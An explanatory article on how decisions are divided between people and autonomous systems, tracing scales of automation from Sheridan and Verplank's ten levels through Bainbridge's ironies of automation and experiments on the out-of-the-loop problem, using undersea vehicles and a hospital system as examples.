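# How decisions are divided between people and autonomous systems, from remote operation to unsupervised work

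## What an autonomous system decides, and what people keep

An autonomous system is a machine or computer program that makes some decisions without human control. Examples include undersea survey vehicles, driverless trains, self-driving cars and software agents that write and run code. These systems differ widely in what they decide and how closely people watch them. In this field, "deciding" means selecting one of several courses of action, and the term does not imply that the system has a mind. People used to make these decisions and still make many of them. Since 1951, engineers, psychologists and regulators have looked for ways to describe who makes which decisions.

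Burton, Habli and colleagues (2019), in *Mind the Gaps*, place autonomous systems on a spectrum. At the lower end are advisory systems, such as software that recommends a treatment to a doctor. The software does some or most of the deciding, and the person in charge remains responsible for carrying out the recommendation. At the upper end, people hand over both the decision and the action. Burton and colleagues count this growing transfer of decisions among the root causes of two problems. Engineers have trouble specifying such systems completely, and a responsibility gap arises when a person helps to cause a harm without having had the control that blame requires.

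Some systems have long operated without human control in some settings. *The Safety of Autonomy* (McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of London's Docklands Light Railway, where physical barriers keep people off the tracks and a signalling system controls the traffic. Newer systems work in surroundings that are complex, changing or only partly observable, and they pursue goals that nobody has fully specified. A person driving from York to London fills in the missing details on the way. A driverless car has to do this without the understanding of the world that people acquire as they grow up.

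Automation is a wider term than autonomy and covers any machine that does what a person would otherwise do, whether or not the function takes judgement. Some writers use the word more narrowly. The National Academies' *Leveraging Unmanned Systems for Coast Guard Missions* (2020) defines an automated system as one that follows rigid rules and leaves everything outside them to an operator, and an autonomous system as one that forms several courses of action and selects one. By that test, a vehicle that follows a stored list of headings is automated, and one that plots its own way around a wreck is autonomous. Many vehicles do both in the same hour, so the test works better on single functions than on whole machines.

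### Sensing, understanding, deciding, acting

McDermid and colleagues describe an autonomous system as repeating a cycle of four steps: sensing, understanding, deciding and acting. In an undersea vehicle, for example, a gauge measures the water pressure and sonar picks up an echo. In what engineers call understanding, software uses the pressure to calculate the vehicle's depth and the echo to detect a solid object some distance ahead. The measurements and the conclusions from them form a world model, a continually updated picture of the system's situation. The software then selects a course of action that serves the system's purpose, and the thrusters push the vehicle to one side. Its surroundings change, and the next measurements start the cycle again.

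An autonomous system can make a bad decision because it has wrong information about its surroundings, or because it chooses poorly when the information is right. McDermid and colleagues provide a separate safety analysis for each. Burton and colleagues illustrate the first problem with a self-driving car. Its image classifier might give an object an 83% probability of being a pedestrian in one video frame, but 26% in the next, with 67% for a road sign, even though the two frames look identical to a human.

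The cycle also explains why a person can make the final decision and still have little control. An operator on a ship might approve every manoeuvre of an undersea vehicle but see nothing of the seabed except what the software draws on a screen, so each approval relies on the software's interpretation. The University of York, in its work on human control of AI, concludes that the more a person's knowledge depends on the system, the more the designers have to assure the system itself, because they can rely less on the person's ability to exercise control.

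### One dive, four decisions

Undersea vehicles are a traditional example. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) introduced the first ten-level scale of automation in its discussion of these machines. They are also a demanding example, because underwater links are slow and carry very little data (Atyabi, MahmoudZadeh and Nefti-Meziani, 2020, *Current Advancements on Autonomous Mission Planning and Management Systems*), so a vehicle without a cable has few chances to refer a decision to a person.

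Suppose a vehicle has to inspect a pipeline at several points and return before its battery runs down. A person or an autonomous system must decide where it goes, which route it takes between the points, how it avoids an obstacle, and when it aborts the job. Atyabi and colleagues work through a very similar journey, past obstacles and through a strong current, at three degrees of autonomy.

Under remote operation, also called teleoperation, a person at a distance controls the vehicle's movements directly and continuously, often through a cable. The operator makes all four decisions. In the version Atyabi and colleagues describe, something unforeseen appears halfway between two points. The operator judges how serious it is, steers past it, and skips a later point to make up the lost time. Remote operation draws on human judgement throughout, but it suffers when the operator gets tired or loses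 attention.

Under supervisory control, a person sets goals and intervenes from time to time, while a computer closes the control loop by comparing the vehicle's actual course with the intended one and making the corrections itself. A National Academies text on telerobots explains that the name comes from an analogy with a human supervisor who directs and monitors a subordinate. The machine need not be far from the person supervising it. On the pipeline dive, the operator names the main targets, and the vehicle fills in the intermediate waypoints, plots a path between them and avoids collisions. If the vehicle falls behind schedule, the operator decides how to rearrange the remaining stops and whether to call off the dive.

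In unsupervised operation, the vehicle also revises its own plan. At each waypoint, its software compares the time spent with the time expected and, if the vehicle is late, changes the route, the schedule or the priority of the remaining tasks. *Guidance of an Autonomous Underwater Vehicle in Special Situations* (2017) describes such a control system, in which an autopilot normally follows the mission plan. When an object lies across the path, other algorithms take over from the autopilot to avoid or identify it. A health monitor diagnoses the hardware, and the software can restructure the mission if a component fails, energy runs short or the error in the vehicle's estimate of its own position exceeds a limit that a person set beforehand.

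| Decision | Remote operation | Supervisory control | Unsupervised operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where to go | Operator | Operator | Operator before launch; the vehicle may reorder or drop stops |
| Which route | Operator | Vehicle, between the operator's targets | Vehicle |
| How to avoid an obstacle | Operator | Vehicle | Vehicle |
| When to abort | Operator | Operator | Vehicle, within limits that people set before launch |

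The vehicle in the middle column is highly autonomous in handling obstacles but has no autonomy over when to give up. Averaging the four answers into a single rating would obscure who decides when to give up, which matters most to an owner who fears losing the vehicle.

People still assign a fully autonomous vehicle's mission and set its scope. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, whose definitions the National Academies reproduce, calls a vehicle fully autonomous when it accomplishes its assigned mission, within a defined scope, without human intervention.

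### In, on and out of the loop

Engineers often describe a person's role by its relation to a loop, the cycle from sensing to acting. A person in the loop must approve each action, a person on the loop may intervene in actions under way, and a person out of the loop has no part in them.

A British code of practice for uncrewed ships, which the National Academies summarise, expresses these positions as levels of control. At "directed", the vessel may suggest actions but carries them out only on command or with permission, so the operator is in the loop. At "delegated", the vessel announces what it intends to do and goes ahead unless the operator vetoes it within a certain time, so the operator is on the loop. At "autonomous", the vessel acts without notifying anyone. The "monitored" level is harder to place because the vessel acts and reports while the operator may watch, but the operator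 is on the loop only if they can still stop what is happening.

A system described as "fully autonomous" can still have a human supervisor. Naval Technology's *Royal Navy projects reach different levels on the path to autonomy* reports that the Royal Navy is pursuing undersea vehicles that run fully autonomously, with no human in the loop but with a human still on it. How useful that supervision is depends on the communication link. McDermid's *Assurance of Remote Inspection Robots* lists the difficulties of such work as limited, intermittent or absent bandwidth, long round-trip delays, and missions that last for months. If an operator has thirty seconds to object and the message takes a minute to arrive, the operator cannot intervene in time, even if the manual describes them as on the loop.

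In software, too, a requirement for approval can become something closer to a veto. *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy* (Cihon, Stein and colleagues, 2025) examined AutoGen, a framework for building AI agents, programs that use an AI model to plan and take actions with tools. Each agent's human-input setting can be "always", "terminate" or "never". With "always", the agent asks for input after every step, but if the developer has also configured an automatic reply, it may carry on after a delay when nobody answers. Cihon and colleagues also ask whether an agent that needs approval after every mouse click is more or less autonomous than one that needs it only after trying several ways of finding information. They suggest that the answer may depend on the kind of action that awaits approval.

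### Seconds, hours and years

The table freezes an arrangement that in practice moves, and it moves on three time scales.

During a task, control can pass between the operator and the vehicle in seconds. An operator might let the vehicle approach a valve by itself, take the controls for the last metre, and then give them back. When the avoidance algorithms described above replace the autopilot, however, one program takes over from another, and the operator's share of the decisions doesn't change.

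The division of decisions shifts from one phase of a mission to the next. A crew may steer the pipeline vehicle by radio at the surface, supervise its descent, and have no contact with it during a long transit at depth. The International Maritime Organization, which regulates international shipping, defines four degrees of ship autonomy and allows a ship to operate at more than one of them in a single voyage. Under the British code, different functions aboard the same ship may also be at different levels of control. *Autonomy and Unmanned Vehicles Augmented Reactive Mission-Motion Planning Architecture for Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) quotes a US defence task force's objection that scales of autonomy imply engineers can design a class of vehicle to operate at one level for an entire mission.

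The whole table may change over years of deployment. In the 1970s, Verplank reported in *Display Aids for Remote Control of Untethered Undersea Vehicles* that submersibles without a cable could only follow simple pre-programmed paths or home in on a target. He proposed helping the operator with a display that predicted the vehicle's movement and laid the prediction over the slow sonar or video picture. In simulations, people using the display steered well in conditions that otherwise made control practically impossible. Four decades later, Atyabi and colleagues surveyed vehicles that plan and re-plan their own paths around changing currents, so decisions about routes and obstacles have largely moved to the machine. But they found these vehicles still confined to very particular tasks, "with little real autonomy".

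People's work also changes, which Burton and colleagues describe as a shift from active control to passive supervision. The University of York warns that staff's existing skills may not be relevant to the new role and that they may need specific new training.

### What a system can do, may do and does

Much confusion about autonomy comes from failing to distinguish what a system can do, what people permit it to do, and what it actually does. An underwater pipeline vehicle may be able to find its own way around a wreck, but its owner may require it to stop and wait for instructions. If it meets no wreck on a particular dive, its track will look the same whether or not that rule was in force.

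The "directed" ship has some ability to reason and respond, but the operator keeps all the authority. Burton and colleagues note that developers of driverless cars also allow the cars to do less than they can, by confining them to parts of a city for which the developers have detailed maps and validation data. The restriction makes the cars less useful but the risks better understood. King's College London's *Trusted autonomous systems in defence* likewise treats the types of decision that commanders delegate as separate from the sophistication and reliability of the equipment.

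Some measures of autonomy cover only capability, not who makes the decisions. Atyabi and colleagues applied one of these, developed at the Draper Laboratory in the United States, to their three imaginary vehicles, and all three received the same score. The measure rates functions regardless of whether the vehicle or a person performs them, so a vehicle guided by a person over a perfect link scores as high as one that guides itself.

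The European Union's AI Act also starts from capability. Under its definition, an AI system runs on machines, is built to work with "varying levels of autonomy", and infers from its input how to produce predictions, recommendations, decisions or other outputs. The European Commission's non-binding *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) set a low threshold for autonomy. A system meets it by producing an output, even just a recommendation, that no person controlled manually or specified exactly. Only systems designed to run solely under full manual control fail to meet it. The definition can therefore cover both the doctor's advisory software and the unsupervised submarine. It does not address what people permit either of them to do, which the Act covers separately in its duties of human oversight.

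Cihon and colleagues scored agents by reading their code, which shows what actions developers have made available and when the program must consult a person. They acknowledge that this method cannot capture unexpected behaviour that appears only when an agent runs in a complex environment. Tests on running systems can sometimes catch such behaviour, but they cost more and may cause harm. An owner faces the same difficulty before a vehicle's first unsupervised dive. People still decide whether to deploy it, but they must do so before they have seen how it behaves alone.

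## 1951–1978: dividing tasks, and the first ten-level scale

Function allocation is the assignment of each task or decision to a person, a machine or both. Its best-known early treatment came from air traffic control, where some people already expected machines to take over the whole job. Ten psychologists, led by Paul Fitts of Ohio State University, studied the problem for the US Air Navigation Development Board. *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System* (Fitts, Frick and colleagues, 1951) describes four possible roles for people in a future system. Machines might do everything, or they might control the traffic while people monitored them. People might perform only certain critical functions, or they might keep primary control and use machines to analyse, transmit and display information.

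### Fitts's lists

To help planners choose, Fitts and colleagues listed what people did better than the machines of 1951 and what the machines did better. People were better at detecting faint light and sound, recognising patterns, improvising, recalling relevant facts from years of experience, reasoning inductively and exercising judgement. The human eye can detect the flare of a match 15 miles away on a dark night, and drivers recognise their own cars from any angle and however dusty they are.

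Machines were better at reacting quickly, applying great force smoothly, repeating routine tasks, calculating, and doing many things at once. In one flight experiment, pilots who had been flying blindfolded and disoriented took an average of 1.55 seconds to start correcting the aircraft when they looked at their instruments. An autopilot would have responded much faster. Machines were also better at holding information briefly and then erasing it completely. People are unreliable at this, which is why controllers often ask pilots to confirm that they have understood a message.

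Some of these entries came from experiments, but Fitts and colleagues described others as little better than informed opinion. They also warned that they could not foresee what engineers would later build. The entry on pattern recognition has dated most obviously, since software now does much of it, including detecting pedestrians for driverless cars.

More controversially, Fitts and colleagues recommended that machines should generally monitor people. For example, equipment could prevent a controller from assigning two aircraft to the same block of space. They reasoned that people with little to do become bored and inattentive, and that a controller who has to take over in an emergency needs to understand the traffic at that moment and shortly before it. Morris Viteles, who chaired the committee that submitted the report, expected some readers to disagree with the recommendation.

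### Jordan's objection

In 1963, the psychologist Nehemiah Jordan argued in *Allocation of Functions Between Man and Machines in Automated Systems* that comparing people with machines was a mistake. To compare them, an analyst has to describe both in the same terms, and in practice these are machine terms, such as speed, force and accuracy. But once someone has described a human function that precisely, an engineer can usually build a machine to perform it. The comparison therefore tends to favour the machine, and people are left with the functions nobody has yet been able to specify.

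Jordan thought that people and machines were complementary, because people are flexible but inconsistent and machines are consistent but inflexible. A designer should therefore ask how the two can work together on a task. In sonar, for example, the equipment picks up an echo that no diver could hear, and an experienced operator may recognise that it comes from a shoal of fish. Asking which is better at "detection" does not help much in designing the display that connects them.

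Fitts and colleagues had found a problem that a task-by-task comparison would miss. Most of the centres that controlled traffic along air routes had new flight-tracking boards, which might have suited the controller's own task but were arranged so that the controller's assistant could not see what the controller was doing. As a result, assistants could not help with many important parts of the work and learned little of the controller's job, and the aviation authority faced the prospect of setting up special schools to train them.

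The lists can still rule out poor assignments, such as asking a person to repeat the same precise movement for hours. But they describe abilities, not how a person and a computer might divide a single decision. Engineers had to work that out for machines far from their operators.

### Why a remote operator has to wait

In 1966, a hydrogen bomb lay on a steep undersea slope off Palomares, Spain, with its parachute still attached. The crewed submersible Alvin found it but became entangled and had to work itself loose. A remotely operated vehicle, CURV, then attached the lifting gear and raised the bomb. In *Superman*, Brooks and Sheridan (1979) used this recovery to show the potential of remote vehicles, which keep people out of danger. At great depths, however, the weight and drag of a cable become a serious problem, and one alternative is to communicate by sound.

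Suppose a vehicle without a cable is working at a depth of 1,600 metres. Brooks and Sheridan put the speed of sound in water at about 1,600 metres per second, so a command takes one second to reach the vehicle and a reply takes one second to return. The link carries about 30,000 bits per second, a hundredth of their figure for optical fibre. A coarse video picture of 128 by 128 dots, at four bits per dot, contains 65,536 bits and adds 2.2 seconds of transmission time. The operator therefore waits about 4.2 seconds after sending each command to see its result.

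An operator who keeps moving the vehicle's arm during those seconds is working from an old picture and may push the arm into something. The safer method is to "move and wait": make a small movement, stop, look at the result, and then make the next one. If fitting a tool onto a valve takes 20 movements of one second each, the job takes:

- with no delay, 20 seconds;
- with move and wait, 20 × (1 + 4.2) = 104 seconds;
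- with a computer on the vehicle making all 20 movements from one command, 20 + 4.2 = about 24 seconds.

In general, *N* movements of *m* seconds with a delay of *d* seconds take *N*(*m* + *d*) seconds under move and wait, but only *Nm* + *d* seconds under local computer control, because the operator waits out the delay once instead of after every movement. At 6,100 metres, deep enough to reach 98% of the ocean floor, the delay rises to about 9.8 seconds and the two totals are 216 and 30 seconds.

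This example assumes that the computer moves the arm as well as a person would, but the time lost to the delay is realistic. Brooks and Sheridan cite experiments on manipulation in space by William Ferrell and others, in which a delay made a task take at least four times as long.

Ferrell and Thomas Sheridan proposed supervisory control in 1967 to deal with communication delays in deep space. The operator would teach the computer how to do the work, and could then send a short coded instruction instead of a continuous stream of hand movements. Short instructions also suit a link with little capacity.

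Local control only works if the computer has the information it needs. Brooks and Sheridan distinguish fetching a tool from a rack on the vehicle, which takes the same joint movements every time, from removing a nut on an undersea structure, which requires the computer to have the nut's location. Computer vision was too unreliable in 1979 to provide this. In their system, the operator moved the mechanical hand to the nut, and the computer then turned the nut by adapting a stored sequence of movements to that starting position.

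They tested the system on tasks that included removing nuts, operating valves and digging. Even with no delay and a clear view, computer assistance improved performance with every type of manual control except an arm that copied the operator's movements and let the operator feel the forces on it. Local control therefore had benefits beyond avoiding delay, but a good enough manual control could match it.

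### Ten levels for one decision

When Sheridan and Verplank reviewed the control of undersea vehicles in 1978, they did not think that anyone could yet build a completely autonomous one for such demanding work. Their scale described arrangements between full human control and full automation, so that designers could gain some of the benefits of autonomy without having to achieve all of it. Its ten levels are as follows:

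| Level | How the person and computer divide the decision | What changes from the level below |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The person works out the options, chooses one and gives it to the computer to carry out | Starting point |
| 2 | The computer helps by working out the options | Who generates the options |
| 3 | The computer also recommends an option, which the person may ignore | The computer adds advice |
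| 4 | The computer selects an action, and the person decides whether to do it | Who selects |
| 5 | The computer selects an action and carries it out if the person approves | Who acts |
| 6 | The computer selects an action and tells the person early enough to stop it | Approval becomes a veto |
| 7 | The computer does the whole job and has to report what it did | The veto disappears |
| 8 | The computer does the whole job and reports only if the person asks | Who decides whether there is a report |
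| 9 | The computer does the whole job and reports if it decides that the person should know | Who decides whether there is a report |
| 10 | The computer decides whether to do the job at all and, if it does, whether to report | Who decides that the job needs doing |

Suppose the pipeline vehicle from the earlier example meets a wreck. Its software finds that it could pass to the left, to the right or over the top, and selects the left. At level 5, the vehicle waits for the operator to approve. If the acoustic link fails, it stays where it is and uses up its battery. At level 6, the vehicle might announce that it will go left in two minutes and then do so unless the operator stops it. If the link fails after the announcement, the vehicle goes left anyway, because no reply counts as approval. At level 8, it goes left immediately, and the operator finds out about the detour only by asking. The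 software may have analysed the wreck in the same way in all three cases.

The scale uses one number to describe who generates the options, who selects one, who acts, who may veto the action and who hears about it. The lower levels mainly concern the choice of action. Levels 7 to 9 give the computer the same control over the action and differ only in what the person learns afterwards. *Beyond Cooperative Robotics* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2011) describes the scale as mixing the task itself (finding options, selecting one and starting the action) with the teamwork around it (requesting, approving and reporting).

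These elements do not have to change in the order of the scale. For example, a vehicle could act without allowing a veto but report continuously, or it could allow a veto and never report the outcome. Sheridan and Verplank acknowledged other possible variations in a footnote. Johnson and colleagues also point out that level 6 gives the person time to stop the computer, but the original list of functions does not include "stop".

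### The shortened version

The original table took up three pages, with separate columns for what the person and the computer did and arrows showing how one step led to another. Later papers usually reprint a single list that mostly describes the computer's side. Johnson and colleagues reproduce this list from Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), who also applied levels to four kinds of function: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding and acting.

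The shorter list redefines several levels. At level 1, the computer "offers no assistance", whereas in 1978 it carried out what the person had decided. Level 3 originally added a recommendation, but in the shorter list the computer narrows the options to a few, and its recommendation moves to level 4. At level 10, the computer ignores the human, whereas in the original it could still choose to report.

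The change at level 6 matters most for a person's ability to intervene. In the 1978 version, the computer informs the person "in plenty of time to stop it", while the short version allows "a restricted time to veto". A system that gives its operator two seconds to object could fit the short version but would hardly fit the 1978 one.

Sheridan made some of these changes himself. Functionize's *Levels of Automation in Testing* reproduces the wording of his 1980 paper *Computer Control and Human Alienation*, in which the person makes and carries out the decision at level 1, and level 3 already offers a restricted set of alternatives. In the version on PetroWiki, a reference site for petroleum engineers, the person asks the computer for options at level 2. That request appeared in the original's human column but not in the short list. A reference to "level 3" is therefore ambiguous unless the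 writer says which version it comes from.

In his later book *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, Sheridan writes that he and Verplank wanted to counter the popular idea that a system was either automated or not. Critics complained that the scale gave designers no guidance on how to use it, but he says the original was never meant to provide any. He and Verplank thought better computers would replace some human functions while placing greater demands on others.

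Researchers later put the scale to more uses. According to Johnson and colleagues, they made levels of autonomy a benchmark for machine performance and a basis for assigning tasks. Sheridan contributed to this when he joined Parasuraman and colleagues in offering a model as an objective basis for deciding what to automate and how far. He later remarked that people had taken the published levels "more seriously than were expected".

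The scale's original title limited it to "a single elemental decisive step", but later researchers applied it to whole systems of people and machines. When the scale is applied to one decision at a time, the pipeline vehicle could be at level 8 for the detour around the wreck and at level 1 for abandoning the dive.

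## 1983–2014: what happens to people when machines take over decisions

When a machine takes over steering or diagnosis, operators get less practice at the task and follow events less closely, yet they often have to step in when the machine cannot handle a situation. Fitts and colleagues had worried in 1951 about air traffic controllers with too little to do. Researchers returned to the problem in the 1980s. They first reasoned from what they knew of industrial plants and cockpits, and later made automation fail on purpose and measured how well people recovered.

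### The tasks nobody could automate

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, argued that the more advanced a control system is, the more crucial its human operator may become. Bainbridge wrote mainly about process plants, where operators keep a continuous industrial process stable. Designers often automate because they consider people unreliable, but designers make mistakes too, and they leave the operator every task they could not work out how to automate. The operator ends up with an arbitrary collection of tasks, and the designers may have given little thought to supporting that work.

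Taking over in an emergency requires physical skill, which fades without use. An experienced operator can move a process to a new setting quickly and smoothly with a few adjustments, while a beginner's adjustments make the output swing above and below the target. An expert who has spent years watching an automated plant may now control it like a beginner. If the plant then responds oddly, the operator cannot easily tell whether something is broken or the last adjustment was clumsy. Emergencies also tend to call for unusual actions, so the person taking over needs more skill than usual.

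The operator also has to know how the plant behaves. People retrieve such knowledge easily only if they use it often, and Bainbridge doubted that classroom teaching could replace practice. She reported a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of staff who had once run them by hand, and that later generations would not have those skills.

Even a skilled operator needs to know what the plant is currently doing. Operators of manual plants sometimes came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. An operator who has to take over immediately from an automatic controller must act on minimal information until there is time to check and think.

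### Watching a machine that rarely fails

People are bad at monitoring. Bainbridge cited research by Mackworth showing that even highly motivated people cannot effectively monitor a display for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. Plants therefore use alarms, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm system stops working. Requiring operators to keep a log does not solve the problem, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

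*Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation* (Kaber and Endsley, 1997) describes the 1987 crash of a Northwest Airlines MD-80 at Detroit, which only one person on board survived. The crew took off with the wing flaps and slats in the wrong position. They had relied on an automatic warning system, and its failure contributed to the crash. The paper also describes a Boeing 747 whose autopilot compensated for a gradually failing engine, so the pilot did not notice the fault. The aircraft later stalled and fell thousands of feet before the crew recovered it. Bainbridge had warned that automatic control can camouflage a developing fault in this way, and she wanted automatic systems to fail obviously.

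Bainbridge called supervising a computer's decisions "an impossible task". The computer can consider more variables than its supervisor, and do so faster, so the supervisor cannot check in real time that it is following its rules correctly and can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable. And if the plant's owners installed the computer because human judgement was not good enough, it is unclear why the supervisor's judgement should prevail when the two disagree.

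She concluded that if people must monitor a computer's decisions in detail, the computer has to use methods and work at a speed they can follow, even if that is technically less efficient. She also cites a study by Ephrath in which computer assistance made performance worse, because the operators made the decisions anyway and had to check the computer as well.

Bainbridge's remedies depend on how easily the plant can be shut down and how fast a failure develops. Where shutting down is simple and cheap, the system should do it automatically. If the plant can safely be left for several minutes, a person has time to work out what is happening and shut it down by hand. A failure that develops within seconds, as in some nuclear reactors, needs a reliable automatic response. If engineers cannot provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she thought they should not build the plant.

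Operators could preserve their skills by controlling the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or by practising on a simulator. But simulators can't reproduce faults that nobody has thought of, so training for extreme situations has to teach general strategies rather than specific responses. The most reliable systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators get the least practice at work.

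Bainbridge drew on other people's studies and examples from industry and aviation. She gave good reasons to expect trouble, but did not estimate how much worse an operator would perform at one level of automation than another.

### What happened when the automation failed

Researchers call the difficulty she described the out-of-the-loop problem. Supervisors lose awareness and skill, which makes them slow to take over when automation fails. Kaber and Endsley list four components of the problem: operators miss changes in the system, trust the computer too much, lose situation awareness and forget how to control the system by hand. Situation awareness means perceiving what is happening, understanding it and anticipating what will happen next. The problem also arises when drivers have to take back control of a car and when people approve an AI agent's actions out of habit.

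Endsley and Kiris (1995), in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, used a navigation task to study how people lose situation awareness under automation. People made choices with help from an expert system, a program meant to reproduce a specialist's advice, until it failed. Those with lower situation awareness then took longer to decide. Intermediate levels of automation, which left people more control, preserved awareness better than full automation did. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause of the loss was the change from actively working out a decision to passively receiving one.

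If passivity is the cause, designers might avoid the problem by leaving people with something to do. But they need to know which part of a decision to leave. Endsley and David Kaber therefore divided control into four functions: monitoring the situation, generating options, selecting one and implementing it. They assigned each to a person, a computer or both, which produced a new ten-level scale:

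| Level | Monitoring | Generating options | Selecting | Implementing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Manual control | Person | Person | Person | Person |
| 2. Action support | Both | Person | Person | Both |
| 3. Batch processing | Both | Person | Person | Computer |
| 4. Shared control | Both | Both | Person | Both |
| 5. Decision support | Both | Both | Person | Computer |
| 6. Blended decision making | Both | Both | Both | Computer |
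| 7. Rigid system | Both | Computer | Person | Computer |
| 8. Automated decision making | Both | Both | Computer | Computer |
| 9. Supervisory control | Both | Computer | Computer | Computer |
| 10. Full automation | Computer | Computer | Computer | Computer |

"Shared control" and "supervisory control" have narrower meanings here than usual. Under shared control, the person and the computer both propose options and both carry them out, but they need not act on the same control at the same time. Under supervisory control, the person only helps with monitoring.

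Kaber and Endsley tested the levels on 30 university students, using a simulation in which boxes of different colours and sizes moved towards the centre of a screen. The students received rewards for eliminating boxes and penalties for those that reached the centre. They could not eliminate every box, so they needed a strategy.

In two of the four ten-minute trials, the automation failed three times at random intervals, and the student had to work manually for one minute each time. In the other two, the experimenters froze the simulation three times and asked questions to measure situation awareness.

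While the automation worked, students dealt with the most boxes at levels 2 and 3, where they did the planning and the computer helped to carry it out. They dealt with fewer when the computer also helped to generate options. But the fewest boxes reached the centre at levels 7 and 8, and the most under manual control. The best level therefore depends on whether a designer wants high output or few omissions.

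After a failure, students took longer to recover at levels 3 and 8, and then dealt with fewer boxes. Both levels let them queue boxes in advance for the computer to process. Kaber and Endsley suggest that students who were planning ahead paid less attention to what was happening. Although the person generated and selected every option at level 3, it went from one of the best arrangements to one of the worst when the automation failed. In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, Endsley and Kaber (1999) concluded that, in general, people benefit most from automating implementation in normal conditions, but recover less well from failures if they have had no part in implementation.

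More surprisingly, students had better situation awareness, or understanding of the state of the task, at levels 6, 8, 9 and 10, where the computer selected the strategy or helped to do so. The researchers attributed this to the lighter workload, which left more time to look at the boxes. At level 8, students understood the task relatively well but still recovered slowly, so awareness alone does not explain how people cope with a failure.

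The experiment measured what happens when a person's attention is elsewhere, in a game the students had no professional experience with. It provides little evidence about the gradual loss of skill that worried Bainbridge. No student watched the automation for years, or even for the half hour after which vigilance fails.

### Four stages, each with its own level

A single number poorly describes an arrangement like level 7, where the computer generates the options and the person selects one. The 2000 model by Parasuraman and colleagues instead gives a system a profile, with a separate level of automation for each of its four stages, from acquiring information to acting.

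Consider a hypothetical hospital system for treating patients whose blood pressure suddenly drops:

| Stage | What happens | Level of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Acquiring information | Sensors measure blood pressure and heart rate, and software draws attention to abnormal readings | High |
| Analysing information | Software combines the readings into a probable diagnosis, which the doctor can check against them | Medium |
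| Selecting a decision | The doctor chooses the drug and the dose without a recommendation | None |
| Acting | A pump delivers the dose at the rate the doctor has set | High |

If the hospital adds software that recommends a drug, the level of automation rises only at the third stage. It rises there again if the software starts treatment unless the doctor objects within a minute, even though the sensors, the diagnosis and the pump have not changed. The ten levels that Sheridan and Verplank proposed in 1978 mostly describe differences at this stage.

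Parasuraman and colleagues also proposed criteria for choosing the levels. The primary ones concern the effects on people: mental workload, situation awareness, complacency and loss of skill. The secondary ones include the reliability of the automation, the risks of its decisions and actions, and how easily it fits with other systems.

In the hospital, one reason to automate the diagnosis is that it would probably reduce the doctor's workload during an emergency. If doctors then stopped looking at the readings, their complacency would be a reason to choose a lower level of automation, or a display that kept the readings in view. The secondary criteria matter most at the third stage. A wrong diagnosis on a screen does no harm until someone acts on it, but software that also starts the treatment can injure a patient before anyone notices the mistake. The criteria cover what a designer should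 examine, but two designers could weigh workload against skill differently and choose different profiles for the same hospital.

Hancock (2013), in *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance*, had twelve professional pilots track, monitor and attack targets in a flight simulator, with targeting either manual, partly automated or fully automated. With partial automation, the computer located and identified a target, and the pilot kept final control over releasing the weapon. With full automation, the computer released the weapon too. The pilots always tracked manually, but they tracked more accurately when targeting was at least partly automated, because the automation freed capacity for tracking.

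### Combining eighteen experiments

Most of these experiments were small, and their results did not all agree. In 2014, Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens and two colleagues combined 18 of them in a meta-analysis to test what they called the lumberjack effect, after the saying that taller trees fall harder. They expected more automation to improve performance and reduce workload while it worked, but to make performance worse when it failed.

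In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, a later defence of this work, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues explain which experiments qualified. Each had to vary the degree of automation (DOA), measure performance on the automated task, and measure either performance after an unexpected failure or situation awareness beforehand.

"Degree of automation" combines the levels and stages of the 2000 model. A system has a higher degree if it has a higher level at the same stage, automates a later stage, or both. This ranks systems but does not measure how far apart they are. It does not establish whether a system that analyses information completely but leaves the decision to a person is more automated than one that analyses little and recommends an action. None of the 18 experiments required such a comparison.

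For each experiment, the researchers calculated how closely the ranking of degrees matched the ranking of results, using a measure called Kendall's tau. A value of +1 means that every increase in automation went with an increase in the result, −1 means that every increase went with a decrease, and 0 means that there was no consistent direction. They then averaged the values. Not every experiment measured everything, so the averages rest on different numbers of experiments:

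| Result | Experiments | Average tau | As automation increases |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 | Improves |
| Performance after returning to manual control | 9 | −0.34 | Gets worse |
| Workload as people report it | 12 | −0.24 | Falls |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 | Falls |

The benefit in normal operation is the best-supported result. The workload result is weaker and fell short of the researchers' threshold for statistical significance. The evidence that more automation worsens performance after a failure comes from only nine experiments. Performance fell with more automation in five of them, showed no consistent direction in two, and rose in two, though barely in one.

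The experiment by Endsley and Kiris fits the pattern well, with a value of −0.84 for performance after failure. Endsley and Kaber's study of ten levels does not fit, because situation awareness improved with more automation and the value for performance after failure is close to zero. One might expect a value near zero if queueing boxes mattered more than a level's position on the scale.

Tau also measures only the direction of a difference between conditions. A half-second difference counts as much as a half-minute difference in the same direction, so a designer cannot use the averages to estimate how much slower people will be to recover.

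The harm seemed most likely when automation went from analysing information to selecting an action. In the hospital, this happens when the software goes from offering a diagnosis to recommending or choosing a drug. A doctor given only a diagnosis still has to think through the treatments, and would have some idea of what to do if the software stopped working. The doctor can skip that step when the software recommends a treatment. This is a plausible explanation, but the meta-analysis compared experiments that differed in many other ways, so it cannot establish the cause.

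If the trade-off is real, the best degree of automation depends on how often the system fails. Suppose software that only analyses saves 20 seconds per case, but each failure loses one hour. Software that also selects an action saves 30 seconds per case, but each failure loses four hours because people recover more slowly. With one failure in 1,000 cases, the first saves about 4.6 hours overall and the second about 4.3. With one failure in 2,000 cases, they save about 10.1 and 12.7 hours. Both save the same amount of time at one failure in 1,080 cases, where the extra 10 seconds saved on each case add up to the extra three hours lost in the failure.

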